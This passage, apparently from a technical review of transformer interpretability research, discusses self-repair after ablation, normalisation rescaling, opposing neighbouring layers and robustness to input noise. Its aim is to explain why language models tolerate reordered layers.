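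At layer 23 of 32, the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later response. The response was therefore very predictable from the loss, but the 92% is not the share of the loss that it restored. By that depth, almost all of the response came from the feed-forward steps. The model was trained without dropout, so self-repair can develop without it. Dropout may still help to explain GPT-2's tolerance of layer swaps.

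The method shows much less about early layers. Replacing them did a lot of damage, but they had almost no direct effect for later layers to restore. The same problem applies to any middle layer that mainly prepares information for other layers.

### Single heads and normalisation

Rushing and Nanda replaced one attention head at a time in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of ordinary text. For many late heads, later components made up for part of the loss. Sometimes this compensation was larger than the head's original effect, so the prediction improved. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head, and averages over a whole text hide most of this variation. They found similar results in other Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models.

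Some of the repair comes from normalisation alone. If only the final normalisation step follows the head, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where the model divides the residual stream by S before the change and by S′ after it. Losing a head usually shortens the stream, which makes S′ smaller than S and magnifies everything that remains. With a logit of 10, a ratio of 1.02 and a lost direct effect of 0.5, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

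On average, this rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough guide. It comes from the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect, and they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% because the raw ratios were often extreme. The figure is also a share of the head's direct effect, not of all repair.

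Rescaling doesn't require layers to share a representation, so it is a clear case of generic robustness. But the final normalisation centres the logits on zero and then multiplies them all by the same factor. This can make the model more confident without changing which token ranks first. Rescaling could therefore reduce the rise in perplexity after a reordering, but it can't explain why a reordered model still ranks the right token first.

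The rest of the repair depends on particular components. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda looked at the last feed-forward step, which has 11,008 neurons. In over 40% of cases, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the lost head's direct effect. Many such neurons counteract the head's effect when it is working and do so less when it is gone. The neurons that repair most differ between texts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

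### Does the network detect damage?

McGrath and colleagues describe two simple circuits in which removing a signal x does not change the output. In the first, a later component always adds −x, so the output is zero with or without the signal, and no component has to detect the removal. In the second, the later component adds nothing while x is present, so it has to detect when x is missing and supply the missing value.

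Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like detection is usually the first kind of circuit. They studied how four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons step by step from their normal values towards the values they take for a matching statement with the opposite answer. The support that a later unit gave to the correct verdict roughly followed a straight line:

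E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 halfway to the opposite values and −1 at the opposite values. The slope γ measures how strongly the later unit depends on the original signal, and "own" is the unit's contribution at the halfway point, where the signal is neutral. A unit with own = 0 and γ = −1 subtracts 1 in the intact model and nothing at the halfway point. Its contribution rises by 1 because it stops subtracting, which can look as if it added 1 in response to the damage.

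Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at values in between fairly well, with R² from 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. A unit that switched on only after severe damage would not follow such a line. But Ahmad and colleagues chose units that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, and measured them on one task at one token, so other kinds of repair may work differently.

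They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. This is consistent with the 30% figure, because losing a head often shortens the residual stream, but changing a neuron to a value from the opposite answer doesn't necessarily do so.

### From one component to a dozen layers

Most of these experiments damage one component and leave everything after it in place. Reordering twelve middle layers changes the input to all twelve, and some of the layers that might repair the damage are also out of place. If layer 20 normally compensates for layer 18 but now runs before it, it can't respond to layer 18's output. Only the layers after the reordered stretch can respond to the whole error.

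Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) come closer to this situation in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* by removing many attention heads at once. Their prompts mention two names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". Some heads copy the right name forward, and others suppress it. Gupta and colleagues measured the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one.

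In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten most important copying heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression contributed 0.32 of this, and changes in other heads and feed-forward steps contributed 0.51. Normalisation accounts for most of the rest. The suppressing heads normally subtract only 0.41 logits, so this part of the repair was already near its limit. Once suppression reaches zero, these heads can't add to the repair unless they begin to support the right name.

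Repair also became less effective in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models at the point where the removed heads had taken away 0.5 logits of direct effect. Pythia-410M recovered all of it and ended slightly above its normal score. In Pythia-12B, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost. The larger model had much less suppression to release, 0.2 logits compared with 1.1 in Pythia-410M.

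In Sun and colleagues' tests, all three sizes of Llama2 tolerated missing layers about equally well. If self-repair were the main reason for layer-order tolerance, we might expect larger models to tolerate reordering less well. The result is therefore evidence against relying too heavily on self-repair as an explanation, though the models and tasks differ, and removing layers is not the same as reordering them.

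Gupta and colleagues also blocked some of the repair by holding selected later heads at their normal outputs. In a second test on Pythia-12B, the removed heads had a direct effect of 0.85 logits. The damage was 0.58 logits when the other heads were free to change, 0.88 when the main backup heads were held fixed, and 1.02 when the suppressing heads were held fixed too. The larger model therefore still has protective responses, even though they restore less overall. Experiments on layer order need this control, but no published study appears to have applied it to reordered layers.

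Reordered layers still run, so reordering may be more comparable to damage that weakens components than to damage that removes them. In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten copying heads so coarsely that the heads lost 1.70 logits of direct effect, but the output lost only 0.54 logits. Repair can therefore offset a large share of the damage when several components work badly at once, at least in a small model on a simple task.

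Adding up twelve single-layer results is still a poor way to estimate the damage from twelve misplaced layers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds that removing one circuit can make seemingly weak components important. Removing those components next may therefore do much more damage than removing them from an intact model. Self-repair can plausibly reduce the harm from a large reordering, but these experiments don't show that it is enough by itself.

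### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

Layers also partly cancel one another's contributions in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* measured the cosine between the contributions of every pair of layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the contributions of neighbouring layers pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2 and some pairs reaching −0.4. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of each model. Contributions from layers further apart were mostly at right angles or pointed slightly the same way.

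A cosine of −0.2 is small but very unlikely to be accidental in a stream with 4,096 coordinates. Cosines between random vectors with that many coordinates have a standard deviation of about 0.016. In Llama 3.1 8B, cosines between the contributions of neighbouring layers on different tokens had a standard deviation of 0.033, a baseline that accounts for layers writing mainly in a few hundred directions.

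The opposition is learned. In OLMo 7B it was absent 5% of the way through pretraining, had begun to appear by 21%, and then grew stronger. The feed-forward steps do most of the cancelling, since they oppose both the attention and the feed-forward contributions before them. GPT-2 and Phi don't show the pattern. The paper suggests dropout might be the reason, but this is untested.

As the researchers scaled one layer's contribution up to double its normal size, the next layer's opposition to it grew almost linearly. The opposition began to level off at much larger sizes, so it can offset only a limited disturbance.

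#### What the Jacobian adds

To find out which directions a layer cancels, the researchers used its Jacobian J, the matrix of slopes from the order-effect formula. They made it symmetric by averaging it with its transpose:

J_sym = (J + Jᵀ) / 2

For a small change v in the layer's input, v · J_sym v is positive if the layer's response reinforces the change and negative if it opposes it. About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues of J_sym were negative, so the layer opposed changes along about three eigenvectors for every one along which it reinforced them.

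A layer can have a negative eigenvalue without correcting anything. For example, a layer that only copies coordinate 1 into coordinate 2 has eigenvalues of ½ and −½. But this kind of copying produces equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, so it wouldn't explain such a large surplus of negative ones. The count also doesn't measure how strong the opposition is.

The 50 directions in which the previous layer wrote most strongly are more informative. In pairs of layers that opposed each other, the eigenvalues for these directions clustered around −1 and around 0.5. An eigenvalue of −1 means that the next layer completely cancels a small change along that direction. In pairs without the opposition, the eigenvalues clustered around zero. The next layer in an opposing pair therefore removes some of what the previous layer wrote and strengthens other parts, though the 50 directions may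 account for only about 15% of the variance in the previous layer's contribution.

The researchers proposed but did not test the idea that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the ones that don't fit the context. For the final "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next layer might remove the wrong ones.

#### Why correction depends on order

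These results support parts of both explanations. To cancel the previous layer's contribution, a layer has to read from and write to the same directions that layer used, so the two must share at least part of a representation. Cancelling part of a disturbance also damps it, which would make a model more robust, but this works only if the correcting layer runs after the layer it corrects.

Suppose layer f adds 1 to a coordinate that starts at 0, and layer g then subtracts 70% of the coordinate's current value.

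| Layers that run | Final value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| f, then g | 0.3 | 0 |
| g, then f | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| g only | 0 | −0.3 |
| f only | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Swapping the layers does more harm here than leaving out f, because g has nothing to correct when it runs first. Lad and colleagues found that in the middle of real models, swapping layers does less harm than leaving one out. GPT-2 and Phi made up much of their original sample, so many of the layers they tested may not correct each other in this way.

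Llama-3.1-8B is a better comparison because both kinds of experiment used it. Its neighbouring layers oppose each other, yet Garcia found that swapping any of its 31 neighbouring pairs did little harm. So either the correction affects the output less than we would expect from its size, or later layers make up for much of the error.

The second possibility requires layers that are farther apart to share a code. If A, B, C, D becomes A, C, B, D, layer C now runs before B and can no longer correct it, but D comes straight after B and might. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* reports no swap experiments of its own and only cites Lad and colleagues on swaps. Experimenters could measure whether D starts to oppose B's contribution after a swap. If it does, that would be evidence that D can read B's output and that repair contributes to layer-order tolerance.

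The opposition is also evidence against near-independence among the earlier layers of these models. The scaling results show that a layer's output depends on the contribution of the layer before it, which agrees with the strong links between layers that Csordás and colleagues found in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B.

### Typos and other noise in the input

If models tolerated reordering because they damp disturbances of every kind, they should also damp the effects of a corrupted text. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, tested this with typos, scanning errors, changed spacing and capital letters, speech-like errors and homophones. At each layer they averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the clean text and of the corrupted one, and measured

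divergence = 1 − cos(clean average, corrupted average)

Phi-3.5 removed 34–60% of the initial divergence by the final layer, depending on the type of noise, and Gemma-2-9B removed 21–51%. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B removed only 0–5%, and the divergence generally grew with depth. Homophones were an exception, as all three models removed about 35–40% of the divergence.

The difference also depends on model size. In Qwen2.5, the divergence in the deepest third of the layers was 1.6 times that in the shallowest third for the model with 1.5 billion weights, 2.9 times for the one with 7 billion and 4.1 times for the one with 14 billion. Two Llama models showed the same trend.

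The table compares these results with the opposition between neighbouring layers and the evidence on layer order. Dashes mark combinations these studies did not cover.

| Family | Do neighbours oppose each other? | Divergence from input noise | Changes in layer order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Yes | Mostly accumulates | Neighbour swaps did little harm in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Mistral | Yes | Mostly accumulates | Mistral-7B tolerated large changes about as well as Llama2-7B |
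| Qwen | Yes, in Qwen2 | Mostly accumulates in Qwen2.5 | 18 of 102 nearby pairs passed Garcia's swap test in Qwen3-8B |
| Gemma | Yes | Partly absorbed | – |
| Phi | No | Partly absorbed | Kept most of its accuracy after neighbour swaps |
| GPT-2 | No | – | Kept most of its accuracy after neighbour swaps |

Opposition between neighbouring layers evidently isn't enough to absorb input noise, since Llama 3 and Mistral have it and still accumulate the divergence. It isn't necessary either, since Phi-3.5 absorbs much of the noise without it. A model doesn't seem to need either opposition or noise absorption to tolerate a swap. Llama and Mistral models are among the most tolerant of reordering, which is hard to explain if tolerance comes from damping all disturbances.

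This comparison is loose because most rows combine different versions of a model, and noise in the text disturbs a model differently than a changed layer order does. Noise enters before the first layer, while reordering usually leaves the first few layers alone. Noise can also change what a text means. If a typo turns one word into another, the hidden states should differ, and a model that removed the difference would lose information about its input.

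Hidden states can also diverge without much effect on the answers. On three further kinds of typing error, the final divergence in Llama-3-8B was about five times that in Phi-3.5. Yet Llama-3-8B still solved 87–90% of the maths problems it had solved without the errors, compared with 60–72% for Phi-3.5.

Hidden states can also stay similar while predictions get worse. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrupted GPT-2's input texts and used CKA to compare the resulting hidden states with the originals. Shuffling the tokens in part of a text left the hidden states relatively similar, but when the shuffled part covered 30% of the text, the average loss rose from 3.9 to 6.0. Chan and colleagues warn against judging robustness by a single measure. To test whether damping explains layer-order tolerance, experimenters would have to follow the error from a reordering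 through the later layers of the same model and measure its effect on the predictions.

### Does repair need a readable format?

Self-repair makes the distinction between a shared representation space and generic robustness less clear, because a later component can compensate for damage only if it receives information in a form that its weights can use. It can replace a lost contribution only if it can use the information that the lost component used, and it can stop opposing a contribution only if it was already responding to that contribution.

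Rushing and Nanda found that, in the task with two names, later "backup" heads copy the right name when the heads that normally copy it are removed. The backup heads also started copying names when given the residual stream that the earlier heads normally read, which amounts to skipping everything between the two sets of heads. The later heads could therefore use the earlier state without translation, much as the shared-space explanation requires.

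Ahmad and colleagues found a related pattern in the weights when they compared the direction the main neurons write to with the directions each later unit reads from. Units that were better aligned with the main neurons' output tended to respond more strongly to changes in those neurons, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across the four models. Alignment correlated about as strongly with a unit's effect in the intact model, so it isn't specific to repair. This fits their view that repair uses connections that were already active before the damage.

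This kind of repair depends on a shared representation space, while rescaling by normalisation and passive redundancy do not. All three could operate in the same model, so evidence for self-repair is not necessarily evidence against a shared representation space.

However, the representation that self-repair needs may be shared by only a few components. Most known examples are in late layers, partly because researchers look for repair by measuring direct effects on the output. Late layers may respond to one another using the representation for predicting tokens, which could differ from the one in the middle layers. Rushing and Nanda also informally observed that some earlier heads, including those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to be repaired.

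Self-repair further differs from reordering because it only requires later components to use the outputs of earlier ones, as they already do in an intact model. Swapping two layers also requires the originally earlier layer to use the output of the later one, which ordinary self-repair experiments never test.

Rushing and Nanda added an attention head's output back into the same head's input. Some heads then contributed less to the prediction and others more, roughly in proportion to the amount added. In GPT-2 Medium, one head in layer 21 consistently wrote less, as if part of its job had already been done. This head can evidently respond to its own output, which never reaches its input in normal use. Adding the output of a later head that does a similar job would test more directly whether earlier heads can respond to later ones. If the earlier head then did less of that job, both heads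 would be using a common format, and the same response would help the model tolerate having them in the wrong order.
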